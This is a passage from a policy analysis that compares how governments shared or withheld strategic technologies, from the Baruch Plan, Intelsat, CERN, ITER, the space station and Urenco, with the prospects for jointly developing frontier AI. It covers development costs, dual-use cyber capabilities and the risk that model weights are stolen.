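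The Soviet Union stayed out as well. It could have applied, because Intelsat was open to any member of the International Telecommunication Union, but under the interim rules it would have had to share 17 per cent with all the other newcomers. It also had less need for an international system, since most of its long-distance communications were domestic. In 1968 it proposed a rival organization, Intersputnik, which it set up in 1971 but which remained tiny compared with Intelsat.

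### Allies, rivals and the two technologies

| | Plan of 1946 | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|
| What the United States would give up | Its bombs, factories and know-how | Sole control of a civilian system |
| When | Last, after at least five years | Some influence at once, its majority nine years later |
| What its partners would give up | Secrecy about uranium and the right to build a bomb | Money and, at first, the right to build a competing system |
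| Their assurance | An American promise to disarm once controls worked | Votes, a right to leave and a date for new talks |
| Their loss if it failed | Exposed secrets, facing a country with atomic bombs | Part of an investment |

In the earlier formula, L was small for Intelsat's members. A European government that doubted the United States would keep its promises could still join, because it could test those promises for a few years and leave if they were broken. The Soviet Union could not have tested American promises under the Baruch Plan in the same way.

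The technologies differed as much as the partners did, so these cases don't show that the United States could share with allies and not with rivals. Congress cut off even Britain from most nuclear cooperation in 1946, so being an ally was not enough when the technology was that sensitive. Satellites were fairly harmless, yet the Soviet Union still ended up with its own system. Of the four combinations of partner and technology, only sharing satellites with allies produced a joint organization at the time.

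Intelsat's success is little evidence of whether rivals could share a weapon, because its voting rules settled how much influence each member would have over a system they all wanted. No number of votes would have protected the Soviet Union from American bombs. The timing is probably the more useful precedent for rivals. The United States gave its partners votes and technical data from the start and set a date for renegotiating the rest.

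## What the war in Ukraine did to three shared facilities

Russia was working with CERN, ITER and the International Space Station when it began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia, but ITER and the space station partners continued theirs and later extended it.

### CERN lets an agreement expire

Russia had been an observer at CERN since 1991 but was never a member. Its institutes took part in experiments under a five-year agreement that came into force in December 2019.

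On 8 March 2022 the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations. Later that month it stopped admitting new people from Russian and Belarusian institutes and withdrew CERN scientists from those institutes' committees. CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) lists these measures, which left existing work on the experiments largely in place. In June the council said it intended to end CERN's agreements with Russia and Belarus when they expired.

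CERN's agreements with Russia and Belarus would have renewed automatically for another five years unless one side gave six months' notice. In December 2023 the council decided to give notice, and CERN (2023) announced that cooperation would end on 27 June 2024 for Belarus and on 30 November 2024 for Russia. CERN therefore didn't have to expel a member or break a treaty. Scientists of Russian nationality could stay if they worked for an institute elsewhere.

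About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before the war, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Several hundred of them belonged to an institute that CERN exempted from its decision. By September 2024 the decision affected fewer than 500 people, and about 90 others had already moved to laboratories outside Russia. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses.

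The break cost CERN little. Its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments and about 50 million francs' worth of parts for upgrades, which is less than 4 per cent of CERN's annual budget. Other teams also had to learn the departing scientists' jobs, and CERN's research director, Joachim Mnich, thought they had mostly succeeded.

Opponents of the decision cared more about the precedent. In *A Science4Peace initiative*, Ali, Barone and colleagues (2024) objected that Russian scientists would lose access to data and equipment that they partly owned. They asked whether other countries would still invest in a project that might later exclude them. CERN had kept working with Soviet scientists throughout the Cold War. According to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025), the only earlier exclusion was of Serbia and Montenegro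 in 1993, when the UN Security Council required it. So far the precedent hasn't deterred China's particle physicists, who want to join CERN's next collider, though their government has yet to back them.

### The exception at Dubna

The exempted institute was the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, north of Moscow. The Soviet Union and its allies founded it in 1956 as their counterpart to CERN. It has 16 member countries, but Russia provides nearly 80 per cent of its budget and 93 per cent of its staff.

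CERN's agreement with JINR also renewed automatically unless the council gave notice. In June 2024, 13 of the 23 member states voted to end it, short of the 16 needed for a two-thirds majority, according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), which republished an investigation by the science news outlet T-invariant. If renewal had required the same majority, the agreement would have lapsed, because at most ten states could have voted for it.

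The vote on Russia itself may have been nearly as close. The council doesn't publish its votes, but six members reportedly abstained in December 2023: Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland. That left at most 17 votes in favour. If the same threshold applied, the council had no more than one vote to spare.

The 2022 restrictions on JINR remain, so it can't start new projects with CERN or send new people. But *Joint Institute for Nuclear Research ‘deeply embedded’ in Russia’s military efforts* (Physics World, 2026) reported that 321 JINR scientists were still associated with CERN in April 2026.

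Hryn'ova (2026) argues against this exception in *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe*. Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian-born physicist who works on a CERN experiment, points out that Dubna also has the design bureau and factory behind the Kh-101 cruise missile. One of these missiles hit a children's hospital in Kyiv in July 2024. She argues that JINR has trained staff for Dubna's arms companies and worked with them on research and infrastructure. Ukraine imposed sanctions on JINR in August 2025.

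These links are good evidence that JINR helps its neighbours, and a physicist trained on a CERN detector could take useful skills to a weapons company. But the links don't show that anything from CERN has improved a missile. JINR's administration declined to comment on the allegations.

Some of the pressure to close the Dubna route came from Moscow. Mikhail Kovalchuk, who heads the Kurchatov Institute and is close to President Putin, reportedly forbade his staff to seek positions at JINR as a way to stay at CERN. He called the return of Russia's scientists "a gift".

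### ITER keeps its Russian member

Kovalchuk welcomed cooperation with ITER, though he resisted it with CERN. In June 2026 he and ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, signed an agreement in St Petersburg on joint research and the training of young scientists (ITER, 2026). In December he said that Russians would take several posts in ITER's management. Russia had only been a guest at CERN, but at ITER it has a vote and a right to the results, which may explain why he treated the two differently.

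ITER's other members could not legally expel Russia, because their treaty has no procedure for it. The American government began winding down its research ties with Russia in June 2022 but lacked the authority to do so at ITER, as the science-policy reporter Mitch Ambrose noted. In 2025 members of the European Parliament asked how Europe could end its dependence on Russia in the project. The energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, replied that a country could leave only by its own choice, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*.

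Russia also still owed important parts when the war began. The largest, one of the reactor's six ring-shaped magnets, left Russia by ship in November 2022, as Euronews' *Despite tensions, Russia is shipping a giant magnet to France* (2022) reported. The other parts included gyrotrons, which heat the plasma with microwaves, and the switches, conductors and resistors that power and protect the magnets. By June 2026 engineers had installed three sets of Russian gyrotron equipment, according to Life.ru's *Росатом установил три важнейших элемента реактора ИТЭР во Франции* (2026).

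Because members contribute mostly parts, financial sanctions could directly affect only the small share that Russia owed in cash. Moving the parts was harder, and Barabaschi acknowledged problems with shipping and administration. The European Court of Auditors warned that Russia's obligations, in parts and annual payments, put the project at risk of further delay and expense, Science|Business reported.

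Alain Bécoulet, Barabaschi's deputy, said in St Petersburg in December 2026 that ITER was impossible without Russia, according to Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026). This is probably an overstatement, because Europe supplied the other five ring magnets and its manufacturers could presumably have made a sixth, though it might have taken years. The project also depends less on Russia as Russia delivers more of its share, and the large components for the reactor's core have already arrived.

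### Threats and shared flights

The most open threats concerned the space station. On the day of the invasion, Dmitry Rogozin, head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, asked publicly who would stop the station from falling on America or Europe if the United States blocked cooperation. In July 2022 his successor, Yuri Borisov, told Putin that Russia had decided to leave the station "after 2024".

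In July 2022, Roscosmos head Yuri Borisov said Russia would leave the International Space Station after 2024, but he didn't say how long after. That same month, NASA and Roscosmos agreed to carry each other's crew members without charge. An American flew on a Russian Soyuz in September, and the Russian cosmonaut Anna Kikina flew on a SpaceX capsule in October. With this exchange, if one type of spacecraft is grounded, the other can still bring up people who know how to run each half of the station.

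In July 2026 Russia extended its commitment to the station from 2028 to 2030, the date its partners had already chosen, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). The Russian government said the two countries had also worked out a joint programme for winding down flights in late 2030. The announcement came just after a Soyuz delivered Kikina, another cosmonaut and an American astronaut. The two agencies had nonetheless been at odds over air leaks on the ageing station.

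NASA and Roscosmos usually arrange crew exchanges 12 to 18 months ahead, according to NASA's station manager, Dana Weigel (Вести.ru, *NASA намерено продлить соглашение с Роскосмосом о перекрестных полетах на МКС*). This time they extended the exchanges to 2030. Roscosmos said the Americans had asked for this (Петрова, 2026, *Роскосмос продлил перекрестные полеты на МКС до 2030 года по просьбе США*). NASA confirmed the extension in November and said it would keep people on board who could do essential maintenance and spacewalks.

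### Why the outcomes differed

At least four differences may explain why CERN broke with Russia and the other two facilities didn't. Russia was an outside partner at CERN but a full partner in the others. CERN could let an agreement expire, while the treaties behind the other two don't provide for expulsion. CERN's collider could run without new Russian parts. Nobody's life depended on Russian cooperation at CERN, whereas the lives of crews in orbit did.

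The first three explanations all predict what happened at all three facilities, so these cases can't show which of them mattered most. Danger to people can't explain what happened at ITER, where a break would have endangered nobody. It may have been decisive for the station, but the United States could also have lost the station itself in a break, so it is hard to separate concern for safety from the value of the hardware.

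Other projects that Russia had joined help a little.

| Arrangement | Could the others end it? | Likely cost of a break | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN and Russia | Yes, at expiry | Small | Ended in 2024 |
| CERN and JINR | Yes, with 16 votes | Small | Continues under restrictions |
| ITER | No procedure | Years of delay | Continues |
| Space station | No procedure | Danger to crew and station | Continues |
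| FAIR accelerator, Germany | No legal grounds | Replacing Russian parts | Contracts cancelled, Russia still a shareholder |
| ExoMars rover | Yes | About six years' delay | Ended in 2022 |

FAIR, an accelerator centre under construction in Darmstadt, is the most useful comparison with ITER. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, is a shareholder, and independent lawyers found no grounds for excluding it, but Russian organizations still lost their contracts to make components. A treaty without an expulsion clause can therefore protect a country's membership but not its share of the work, so the ITER treaty alone doesn't explain why Russian parts kept arriving in France.

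Dependence on a partner's parts doesn't guarantee cooperation. Russia was due to supply the rocket and landing platform for ExoMars, a European rover that was almost ready to launch. The European Space Agency still suspended the joint mission in March 2022 and accepted a delay until 2028. The delay was a serious loss for the rover's scientists, but it didn't endanger a crew or leave a half-built reactor in Europe, as a break with Russia over the International Space Station or the ITER fusion project could have.

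The subject of the research and its sensitivity seem to have had little effect on how Europe treated Russia. EUROfusion and ITER both do magnetic fusion research, but EUROfusion, the consortium that coordinates Europe's own fusion research, applied sanctions to Russian and Belarusian organizations while Europe kept working with Russia at ITER.

A fifth explanation is that the outcome depended on which governments were deciding. European governments dominate CERN, FAIR and the European Space Agency, and most of them wanted to punish Russia. At ITER they sit alongside China and India, which have not joined the Western sanctions. In *Russia’s invasion has upended the politics of Europe’s largest research facilities*, Cramer mentioned the two countries' membership when noting that ITER had at first said nothing about the invasion. This explanation fits the record about as well as dependence on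 Russian parts does. A project that had both Western and non-Western members but did not need Russian hardware would help to separate the two explanations, but none of these projects meets both conditions.

### A useful channel or a hostile partner's leverage

Supporters of continued cooperation can point out that the station never lost its crew and ITER received its magnet. The station also gave the two governments a reason to talk. When NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, went to Baikonur in July 2026, he met Russia's first deputy prime minister and discussed common technical standards for future stations. Hannes Jung, a German physicist who helped found the Science4Peace Forum, defended CERN's remaining tie with JINR as a channel of communication. But there is no sign that any of these channels restrained Russia in Ukraine.

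Critics see Russia's continued participation in ITER as a reward for aggression. European Pravda's *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026) calls ITER a "sanctions exception" that serves Russia and gives it access to technology with possible military uses. DiXi Group, a Ukrainian think tank, says the privileges and immunities Russia enjoys through ITER could also help it evade sanctions. The ITER treaty limits Russia to peaceful uses of what it receives, but its partners can't easily check what Russian institutes do at home with the knowledge they gain.

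Money is less of a concern. NASA used to buy seats on Soyuz, but since 2022 it has exchanged seats with Russia without payment. Russia paid CERN, and its diplomats in Geneva insisted that it was still doing so. At ITER Russia mostly pays its own factories. Its main gain there was industrial. *俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社), credits the project with giving Russia its own superconductor industry. Expelling Russia in 2022 would have been too late to prevent that, because its factories had to make the superconductor before anyone could wind the magnets.

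The worry about leverage is better founded. Russia's partners on the space station and at ITER had to weigh every sanction against the risk of losing a machine they had spent decades building. That protected the projects, and Russia's place in them, from measures that ended other scientific ties. But it gave Russia little leverage elsewhere. In 2022 Rogozin demanded an end to sanctions on Russia's space industry and didn't get it. Russia stayed on the station because it had no other station to send its cosmonauts to.

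## Which explanation fits all the cases

The war in Ukraine tested how shared facilities hold together, which is a separate question from why governments agree to share them. The usual explanations are that the machine cost too much for one state, that it had little to do with weapons, that a powerful government wanted the project, or that the partners were allies.

| Case | Cost against one state's means | Distance from military use | Separability | Partner's own ability | Sponsor's motive | Outcome |
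|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Too high for one European state | Fairly far, though less clearly in 1950 | High without a reactor | Good physicists, no leading accelerator | Tying West Germany to its neighbours | Pooled |
| Magnetic fusion, 1958 | Affordable | Far | High | Similar in all three leading states | No sponsor | Results shared, machines national |
| Inertial fusion | Affordable for the United States | Close | Low at first | Rivals rediscovered much of it | No sponsor | Withheld, then partly opened |
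| ITER | Very high | Far | High | Similar among the first four partners | Better American-Soviet relations | Pooled |
| Space station | Very high | Medium, because rockets resemble missiles | High, because partners kept their rocket designs | Russia's high, China's low | Supporting Yeltsin and limiting missile sales | Pooled with Russia, closed to China |
| Weapons supercomputers | Affordable for nuclear-armed states | None | High for hardware, low for programs | Varied | No sponsor | National |
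| Baruch Plan | Already paid for | None | Low | Soviet Union behind but catching up | Controlling the bomb before the American lead shrank | Rejected |
| Intelsat | Affordable for the United States only | Medium | High | Low outside the United States | Prestige and influence in poorer countries | Pooled |

### Cost

Cost does not decide which facilities governments share, or they would pool their most expensive ones, including weapons laboratories. France alone spent more on simulating its warheads over 20 years than all of ITER's members together expected to spend on construction when they signed their treaty.

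Cost is better at explaining when governments share. European countries built a fusion machine together only once the next one had to be very large. Cost matters even in weapons design, where Britain and France share an X-ray facility in Burgundy.

The United States, however, joined two projects without needing its partners' money. Russia's participation in the space station raised NASA's costs, and COMSAT had raised its capital before any foreign government joined Intelsat. The United States wanted experience of long spaceflights from Russia and foreign ground stations from its Intelsat partners. A looser version of the cost explanation, in which each partner gets something it can't easily get alone, fits every pooled case, but it also fits many projects that governments never pooled.

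### Uranium centrifuges and the distance from weapons

Distance from weapons is a better explanation. It fits CERN, both branches of fusion, ITER, the supercomputers and the Baruch Plan, and partly fits the space station and Intelsat. It fails badly for Urenco, the company through which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany pooled uranium enrichment.

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need about 3.5 per cent, and weapons about 93 per cent. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall, and pipes carry the lighter gas to the next machine. The same machines can make both reactor fuel and bomb material. An expert group at the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA (2005), estimated that enriching uranium to 3.5 per cent takes six tenths of the work needed to reach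 weapons grade. A large conference room could hold enough centrifuges to produce the material for a bomb.

Governments first tried to keep the gas centrifuge secret. In 1960 Union Carbide, an American contractor, reported that a small hidden plant would not be very difficult to build and would need about four megawatts of power, while the older method needed hundreds of megawatts or more. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) shows that the United States then persuaded the British, Dutch and West Germans to classify their centrifuge research. Atomic Energy Commission chairman John McCone doubted that secrecy would hold but thought it "worth trying".

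The three European countries later pooled the technology mainly for commercial reasons. Each could have secured fuel for its own power stations, but not at a competitive price. Britain also had a political motive. According to *Spinning into Europe* (2002), Harold Wilson's government wanted to join the Common Market and hoped that a partnership without France would weaken French leadership in Europe. An enrichment plant on German soil was also sensitive, so the first German-owned capacity was built in the Netherlands, where an international team ran it.

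The United States could probably have stopped the project. American and British engineers had developed a centrifuge together in the 1960s (Krige, *Hybrid knowledge*, 2012). When Britain wanted to share its design with the Dutch and Germans, the United States threatened to end nuclear exchanges unless it could check the design for American secrets. It eventually decided the design was acceptable (Wellerstein, *More on Centrifuge History*, 2012).

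The partners signed their treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo in March 1970. The treaty, printed in the UK Government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), lets each country take an equal share in the joint companies. All three governments must agree before anyone exports the equipment or passes the information outside the three countries. The companies may not make weapons-grade uranium for weapons, and no partner may help a state without nuclear weapons to acquire them. A government can leave on a year's notice after the first ten years, but the rules on secrecy and weapons still bind it until the partners agree on replacements.

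Each Urenco partner already had a centrifuge programme, so none was teaching the others a technology they lacked. In 1974 they agreed to go on developing separate designs, because none wanted to write off its own investment. Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran bought shares in Eurodif, an enrichment company with one plant in France, and received enriched uranium in proportion, but only France held the sensitive technology. The IAEA group thought that Urenco's model suited partners with their own know-how and that Eurodif's suited partners without it.

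### How the designs reached Pakistan

In February 1972 a British member of parliament asked whether pooling this knowledge might help other countries make nuclear weapons. The minister's answer included an assurance that the pooling was going smoothly (Hansard, 1972). Three months later Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, started work at FDO, a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner.

Khan visited the Almelo enrichment plant within a week, without official clearance, according to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005). In September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test, he offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister. Late that year he spent 16 days translating German centrifuge designs into Dutch. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contacts at nearly 100 suppliers.

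All three treaty partners had to approve a foreigner's access. However, a Dutch security officer never told the joint body about Khan, according to *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British archive file on the affair. Khan's employers also let him take documents home. The file records no grounds for suspecting him before 1975, but Laufer writes that Dutch intelligence began watching him soon after he was hired.

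Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978 and had enough for a weapon by the mid-1980s. Khan later supplied centrifuge parts to Iran and Libya, and probably to North Korea.

Pooling made this theft worse, because without it FDO would probably not have had German designs to translate. Carelessness by one partner could expose the others' secrets. Khan might still have stolen Dutch designs from a purely Dutch programme. Pakistan might also have managed without stolen designs, though more slowly. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, cites Scott Kemp's account of an earlier team of at most 15 people who mastered the centrifuge within 15 months. The blueprints alone were not enough, because Pakistan also had to buy parts abroad in secret.

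The theft did not break up the partnership. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and two German power companies own the rest, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth* (2026). Urenco (2026) announced that it had a record €21.3 billion of orders at the end of 2025.

Urenco's separation of civilian from military work is less secure. In June 2026 the company disclosed that Britain had asked it to help produce fuel for military reactors. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) explains that British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. The treaty bars the joint companies from making such uranium for weapons but doesn't mention submarine fuel, and a separate British plant would face even fewer restrictions. The Dutch foreign minister told parliament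 that Britain had reserved this option from the start and that Urenco had to cooperate. Germany had made no public statement by July. The partners could still block a British plant through their votes in the company that makes the centrifuges.

### Telling military from civilian uses

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe divide "distance from weapons" into distinguishability, which is how easily outsiders can tell a military use from a civilian one, and integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When uses are hard to tell apart, governments need closer inspection to detect cheating. When a technology is widely used in both sectors, inspectors are likely to see secrets unrelated to the agreement.

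| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects (long-range missiles after 1970) | Possible with limited inspection (warships) |
| Hard to tell apart | Possible with close inspection (uranium enrichment) | Worst prospects (drones, cyber weapons) |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 military technologies, which gave them 29 episodes because some changed category over time. Long-range rockets are one of their best examples. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles but wanted to inspect space-launch sites too, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and pads for both. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s its missiles were in silos and its space rockets had become larger and visibly different. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

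By contrast, three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it, and by the 1970s both armed forces and businesses relied on satellites for many purposes. Of the five technologies in the worst category, states reached an agreement only on biotechnology, and that agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

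The theory predicts modest prospects for agreement in the two middle categories, so it is harder to contradict there. The failed missile freeze of 1964 and the successful Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 both count as consistent with it. So would the failed Baruch Plan, which dealt with the same nuclear technology as the 1968 treaty. The treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their bombs, which probably did more to make agreement possible than any property of uranium. Vaynman and Volpe accept that such factors matter and claim only that technology has a separate effect.

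Vaynman and Volpe's data leave out components, communications systems and means of production, so they don't cover weapons supercomputers. They also studied agreements to limit weapons, which differ from agreements to build something together. The space station shows why this difference matters. Vaynman and Volpe put space technology after 1970 in the worst category for limiting weapons, and in 1982 the CIA expected the planned Mir station to provide cover for Soviet military research. Yet by 1993 the United States was arranging to send astronauts to Mir to prepare for a joint station.

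Neither country had to give up its military satellites to join, so neither had to prove that the other's satellites were harmless. Distinguishability therefore seems to matter less for a joint facility than for arms control, unless members promise to stop doing something elsewhere. Disclosure matters at least as much as it does in arms control, because partners may work inside the facility every day. The station's partners dealt with this by keeping their rocket designs to themselves.

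### Sponsors and allies

Most of the joint projects in the table had a powerful political backer, but so did the Baruch Plan, which failed. ITER lost its American sponsor in 1999 and carried on with a smaller design. Sponsorship seems to explain when a project starts and whom the members invite better than it explains which technologies they share.

Opposition has been more decisive than support. Britain limited CERN's fusion group to a survey, and the United States kept China off the space station. American consent also mattered to CERN, the Dutch-Norwegian reactor and Urenco, although the United States joined none of them.

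Alliances explain why Intelsat began with mostly Western members and why the United States gives Britain warhead designs. They don't explain why the United States ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946 or refused to sell computers to France's weapons laboratory. ITER's members include the United States, Russia and China, which are not allies. Alliances may matter most when the know-how is dangerous, because an ally is less likely to use it against the country that shared it. Khan's theft shows the limits of this, since the Dutch were good allies but didn't protect the technology well.

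### How much a few cases can prove

The table has five possible explanations. If each were either present or absent, there would be 32 combinations, and eight cases could cover at most a quarter of them. For example, no case combines a harmless, very expensive machine with determined American opposition.

With so few cases, an explanation can also fit by luck. One that did no better than a coin toss would have a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight outcomes right, and a 3.5 per cent chance of getting at least seven. Someone who tried ten such explanations would have about a 30 per cent chance of finding one that got at least seven right. The real chance of a lucky fit is probably higher, because the cases are not independent. The United States was a leading actor in nearly all of them, and some of the same people, such as François de Rose, appear in more than one.

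Historians also remember the projects that governments built and a few spectacular failures. Barbara Hof had to search archives to reconstruct how CERN's fusion plan failed, and officials must have dropped other ideas without leaving much of a record. If five successful projects all had powerful backers, but 20 forgotten proposals had them too, then only one in five backed proposals succeeded.

Separability poses a harder problem because governments partly create it. CERN's founders left out the reactor, and American officials redrew the boundary around secret fusion research several times. If governments separate out the dangerous part only once they have decided to cooperate, separability is a result of their willingness and can't explain it. The Baruch Plan provides some evidence against this. American planners badly wanted to make reactor fuel useless for bombs, but the physics didn't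 allow it. A fair test would be based on how separable a technology was before negotiations began.

### Conditions that survive

The best-supported condition is that governments don't join a shared facility if they must give up an existing weapons programme to do so. CERN, ITER, the space station, Intelsat and Urenco all let members continue their military work elsewhere, while the Baruch Plan did not. A single nuclear-armed state that gave up its warheads or weapons laboratory to join a common project would refute this.

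Governments also pool know-how that leads directly to weapons only with partners that already have it or are about as close to developing it as they are. Urenco and the nuclear exchanges between Britain and the United States fit this pattern. So does Eurodif, whose members without enrichment technology never received it. A joint enterprise that taught enrichment to a country with no programme of its own would be a counterexample. The condition does not cover sales, gifts or thefts, so it does not rule out cases like Khan obtaining a Chinese bomb design in the early 1980s.

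Members keep paying for a joint facility only while it gives them something they can't get as quickly or cheaply elsewhere. The Dutch-Norwegian partnership weakened once the United States began offering nuclear technology directly, and weapons laboratories with enough work to fill their own computers never pooled them. This explanation would be wrong if a government paid its full share for ten years while running an equally good machine at home.

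Countries that depend on a leading power for security or technology don't complete a shared strategic facility against its firm opposition. Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, was nearly an exception. Washington objected at first, but the two sides settled in 2004, before Europe had launched a satellite. If Europe had completed the system while the objections continued, it would have refuted this claim. The claim is also hard to test because governments that expect a refusal may never ask.

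Finally, rivals begin building a facility together when their relations are improving, though they may keep it running after relations collapse. ITER grew out of the Reagan-Gorbachev summit, and Russia joined the space station soon after the Cold War. This is the weakest of the conditions because both cases involve Washington and Moscow. A single joint facility begun by two rivals while their relations were worsening would disprove it.

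## How frontier AI compares with what was shared and what was withheld

European governments pooled money for CERN because none would pay for a leading accelerator alone. Frontier AI costs far more than any accelerator, but private companies pay for it and own what they build.

### A bill that companies can pay

In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested roughly $400 billion, mostly in data centres and the equipment inside them. At that rate, they spent the equivalent of CERN's annual budget, about 1.4 billion Swiss francs, in less than two days. They spent $65 billion, which an American energy official once estimated as the total cost of ITER, in about two months.

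A single frontier project would need much less than this, because much of the new capacity serves paying customers. Investors also seem willing to keep funding AI. In September 2026 the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing share offerings that could break records, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The United States therefore doesn't need foreign money for AI, just as it didn't need it for Intelsat.

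Cost still matters to governments whose countries have no frontier AI companies. Suppose a joint frontier project costs 100 and is worth 15 to each member. If seven members split the cost, each would pay about 14.3 and gain about 0.7. But each could instead rent an American model for 2 and get most of the benefit, say 12, for a gain of 10. The joint project would need 20 members to match that.

Governments have kept paying for joint facilities only while these gave them something they couldn't get as quickly or cheaply elsewhere. Renting frontier AI doesn't give a state independence, because a supplier can raise its prices or withdraw its best model, and the supplier's government may order it to do either. In the example, a state that values protection against this at more than 9.3 should prefer the seven-member project to renting. For these countries, the remaining cost motive depends mostly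 on how much they will pay for that protection.

### One model for repairs and attacks

CERN could leave out the reactor because an accelerator works without one. Leaving code-breaking out of a frontier model is harder, because it draws on the mathematics and programming skills that developers want the model to have. Finding a software flaw to repair it, for example, takes much the same work as finding one to exploit.

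In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its researchers had used a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two cryptographic methods, though neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that one attack significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works on AES, a very widely used cipher, when it is reduced to fewer rounds of scrambling.

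The next discoveries were more serious. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the newest American standards, which rely on different mathematics, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. Even so, both plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended.

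The companies promptly informed the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and have restricted access to the findings. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the public warnings began badly. On 2 December the National Security Agency called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately, and eight technology companies backed the call. The same day, the agency joined other officials in denying any "immediate and widespread threat", and even specialists struggled to tell how serious the problem was.

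CERN's duty to publish its results would not have worked here, because publishing a way to break widely used cryptography would help attackers until everyone had replaced that cryptography. An international AI laboratory would therefore need rules for keeping secrets, and its members would have to decide which government to tell first about a weakness. That government might be able to protect its own messages, or read other people's, before the other governments knew about the weakness.

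Developers have dealt with hacking by restricting who can use a capability instead of what it can be used for. Mythos Preview was so much better at hacking than its predecessors that in April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, so that they could secure their software. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI did something similar in September. It rated its Astra model "critical" for cybersecurity, Axios reported, and at first limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

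The National Ignition Facility admits outside astronomers on similar terms. But a laser shot for an astronomer reveals nothing about a warhead, while a model's weights contain all its abilities. The developer can share some of those abilities and withhold others only as long as it runs the model on its own computers.

Military planning is at least as hard to separate from civilian use, because a model that can organize a company's deliveries can presumably help to organize an army's. This makes a joint AI laboratory hard to reconcile with the best-supported condition from the historical record, that governments don't join a facility if they must give up an existing weapons programme. The laboratory could let members keep separate models for their armed forces, but they would have less reason to pay for the joint model if their own were as good. If a treaty instead reserved the most capable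 models for the laboratory, each member would have to give up the best version of a military tool, and negotiators would face the same problems as the Baruch Plan.

### What a thief can carry away

Unlike CERN's 27-kilometre tunnel, a frontier AI model can be stolen by copying its weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive or can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. The original stays in place, so its owner may not notice the theft.

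Someone who steals a frontier model's weights can use them almost immediately, whereas Pakistan needed more than two years and many foreign parts to enrich any uranium with the centrifuge blueprints that A. Q. Khan had stolen. Running the stolen model takes far fewer computers than its developer used to train it. But someone with only the weights would not learn how to train the model's successor, which takes data, methods and experienced staff.

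Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a finding by the research organization RAND that companies may be unable to protect their weights from determined states without government help. This is a good reason for one government to get involved, but it is also a reason not to involve many. Suppose five member states each keep a copy, and each copy has a 5 per cent chance of theft in a given year. The chance of losing at least one is

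1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

or 23 per cent. The real risks would not be fully independent, since one flaw in shared software could expose every copy, but each extra site still gives thieves another target. Members could reduce the danger by keeping the weights in one place and sending their questions to it. The host would then hold the capability, and the others would have to trust it to keep answering.

Some developers release their models' weights. Chinese companies have released many of the best open models, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Beijing is courting other countries with open-source AI. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Withholding a stronger model therefore keeps its capabilities from others only until an open model catches up.

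Governments could keep training methods secret even after models with open weights have spread. A downloaded model resembles the finished rocket engines that the United States let India buy without the know-how to make them. Whoever downloads the model can copy it without limit but can't necessarily improve on it. Companies elsewhere may still work out the same training methods on their own.

### The government doesn't own the model

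Weapons laboratories belong to governments, and even COMSAT, the private company behind Intelsat, was created by Congress. Private companies developed frontier AI with little state involvement, a history Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts with that of nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. A government that wants to contribute a frontier model to a joint project must therefore first obtain one.

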